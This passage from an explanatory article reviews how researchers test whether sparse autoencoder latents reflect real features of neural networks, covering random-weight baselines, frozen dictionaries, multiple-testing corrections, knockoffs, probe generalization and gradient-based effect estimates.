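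A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE and used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens activate the latent. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random weights was larger for small models. A high average score on this test therefore doesn't show that training produced the features.

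The SAEs did find different kinds of feature in trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. With random weights, most latents at every depth responded to only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, which suggests more abstract features. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from a trained model than from a random one.

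Part of the explanation may be that sparse structure in the text can survive random weights. If the input to a layer is a sparse sum Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix R gives (RD)z, a sparse sum with the same latents and different atoms. The architecture may also contribute, since Heap and colleagues found that a small random network made even Gaussian inputs easier to describe sparsely. They leave open which effect matters more.

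The main reply was that the explanation test is too easy. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter accepted the results but thought the automatic explanation method partly accounted for them. A latent that responds to a single token is the easiest kind to describe, and random networks give many of those. Bricken and colleagues had already tried random weights in their one-layer model and found many single-token features, along with others they could not sensibly interpret. Gerasimov and colleagues found that agreement between seeds also separates trained from random networks for GPT-2.

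A weather model shows more clearly which features come from the data and which from the architecture. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained SAEs on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's forecasting network. Many latents followed daily or seasonal cycles, but so did latents from a GraphCast with random weights, because the atmospheric data have those cycles. Other latents in the trained network followed the grid GraphCast computes on, often regardless of the weather. One latent followed tropical cyclones, and there is evidence that the network uses it, because strengthening it made GraphCast forecast stronger storms and weakening it made the storms weaker.

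### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues also kept a trained network and randomized part of the SAE. In their frozen-decoder SAEs, the atoms stay at random values while the encoder learns. In frozen-encoder SAEs, the encoder's directions stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the atoms. In soft-frozen SAEs, each atom can move as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stays at least 0.8.

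The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 atoms and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy measures how well a single latent classifies texts, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing test replaces, for example, some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". An edit scores well if it changes the country the model names without changing other facts, such as the language.

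| | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Automatic explanations scored 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features, which they present as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of SAEs.

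But their summary that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than frozen versions in all 30 comparisons, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, with only three seeds each.

Training can also move the soft-frozen SAE's atoms well away from their random starting directions. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction still has a part of length 0.6 that can point in any perpendicular direction. It can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a true feature, while a typical random atom in 2,304 dimensions has one of about 0.02. Raising the minimum cosine to 0.95 shortens the perpendicular part to 0.31. Scores then fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 for probing and from 0.728 to 0.681 for editing, so this freedom to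 move explains only part of the result.

The fully frozen versions still learn something. An encoder can learn when a concept is present even if the atom attached to it is random, which may be why the frozen decoder does well on probing and badly on editing. These baselines show that a good probing score doesn't establish that an atom is correct, though the trained atoms could still be correct.

### Thousands of latents and one label

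Random encoder directions can reach a probing accuracy of 0.64 partly because there are so many of them. Korznikov and colleagues point out that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

Suppose an analyst tests 16,000 latents for a correlation with a label, such as whether a film review is positive, and accepts every latent that is significant at the 1% level. If none of them is related to the label, about 160 will still pass by chance. If 40 are related and all of those pass, the list will have about 200 latents, and about 80% of them will be false positives.

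The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0000006 here. This makes even one false match unlikely, but it also excludes real features with weak correlations. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false matches in the list it keeps. For a rate of 10%, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and keeps the longest list whose last entry, at position i, is at most 0.1 × i/16,000. If the 40 real latents have very small p-values, the list will have about 44 entries, of which about four are false matches.

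*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Without a correction for multiple tests, the analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper deliberately repeats the mistake with BERT, a language model, after randomizing all its weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some principal components of the activations correlate with sentiment at the 5% significance level, but the correlations are weak and would probably not remain significant after a correction.

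However, a probe trained on the same random activations also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't help here, because the activations do contain information about sentiment. A random network can preserve which words a sentence contains, and words such as "terrible" indicate its sentiment.

The paper therefore recommends repeating the whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If none of 20 copies scores as high as the trained network, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Other controls take less compute, such as shuffling the labels or randomly rotating the activations. Shuffling the labels shows how strong a match can arise by chance, while the random-weight copies show how strong a match the text and architecture can produce without training.

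### Knockoffs

Separate tests for each latent have another weakness. A latent may match a label only because it tends to be active together with another latent that does. Model-X knockoffs, a method from statistics, instead test whether a latent carries information about the label that the other latents lack, while controlling the false discovery rate. The method has four steps:

1. Generate a fake copy of each latent, called its knockoff, without using the labels. The knockoffs must resemble the originals so closely that swapping any set of latents with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the originals and knockoffs unchanged.
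2. Fit one model that predicts the label from the latents and the knockoffs together.
3. For each latent j, compute W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|, where β_j is the weight of the latent in the model and β̃_j the weight of its knockoff.
4. Find the smallest t for which (1 + the number of latents with W ≤ −t) divided by the number with W ≥ t is at most the target rate, and keep the latents with W ≥ t.

If a latent adds no predictive information, the model is equally likely to rely more on the latent or on its knockoff, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many useless latents have W at or above t.

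Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to an SAE with 32,768 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. Enkhbayar tested the 512 latents with the highest average activity, using logistic regression with an L1 penalty and a target rate of 10%. At a threshold of t = 0.158, the method kept 129 latents. By the formula in step 4, at most 11 latents could have had a W of −0.158 or lower.

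The 10% guarantee depends on the knockoffs having the right distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the latents. But SAE latents are often exactly zero and usually can't be negative, while a Gaussian knockoff is almost never zero and is often negative. Swapping a latent with its knockoff then changes the joint distribution, which violates the condition in step 1, so the actual false discovery rate could be higher than 10%. Even with perfect knockoffs, the 10% limit applies to the average over repeated studies, so more than 13 of these 129 latents could be false.

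A latent can fail the test for lack of data, so Enkhbayar isn't justified in concluding that the other 75% of the latents represent noise or spurious correlations. If an SAE splits one real feature between two similar latents, both may fail because neither adds much information beyond the other. The reported accuracy of 77.4% is for the sentences used in fitting, so it doesn't show how well the latents predict sentiment in new ones. A random network also preserves words that reveal sentiment, so its latents could pass a knockoff test too.

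### Probes on new data

If SAE latents correspond to the concepts a network uses, a classifier (or "probe") built on a few of them should perform better on unfamiliar data than one that can use every coordinate of the activation. Korznikov and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 as evidence that SAE features generalize poorly.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on raw activations in four difficult settings: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. SAE probes did better on some data sets, but adding them to the ordinary methods available to choose from did not consistently improve results. Heindrich and colleagues studied whether a model represents a question as answerable. Ordinary probes did better than SAE features on data like the training data. On other data sets, SAE features ranged from almost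 no better than guessing to better than the ordinary probes.

The baseline matters in such comparisons. MacMillan and Ouellette's cyclone latent had an F1 score of 0.48 for detecting cyclones (1 is perfect), while the best single neuron scored 0.01. This is good evidence that the SAE found a direction that detects cyclones better than any single neuron does. It doesn't show that the latent would beat a probe trained on all the neurons, a baseline that SAE probes often failed to beat in language models.

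Weak probing results remove one of the more practical arguments for thinking that an SAE's latents are the network's own concepts. They don't prove that the latents are false, because the information the SAE discards in its residual could also explain the weak results.

### From a match to an effect

A latent can match a label reliably on new data and still have no influence on the output. Suppose two coordinates of an activation are equal on all ordinary text, and the network's output depends only on the second. The first coordinate then predicts the output perfectly on that text, but changing it alone does not affect the output. Testing on more ordinary text cannot show which coordinate the output depends on, because the two never differ there.

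*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves more generally that if an edit moves activations in a direction in which they never vary naturally, correlations, significance tests and probe weights can't determine even the sign of its effect on the output. An analyst with access to the network can instead compute the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in the activation. Multiplying the edit by the gradient and averaging over prompts gives an estimate of the edit's effect.

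Guo and colleagues tested this on SAEs for GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. For latents selected by a statistical test, the gradient's estimate of the effect of a small edit along the atom was typically only 3–5% of what a linear probe implied. When they set single latents to zero and the output changed, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17–35% for the probe. In many of its failures, the probe predicted no change because it read only the last token of the prompt and the latent was active earlier.

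In one example, Gemma-2-9B was given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that the statistical test ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

Gradients also have limits, because they describe small changes. For edits as large as a latent's highest observed activity, the gradient nearly always predicted the direction of the effect. At five times that size, the actual effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted amount, so an analyst planning an edit that large has to make it and measure the result.
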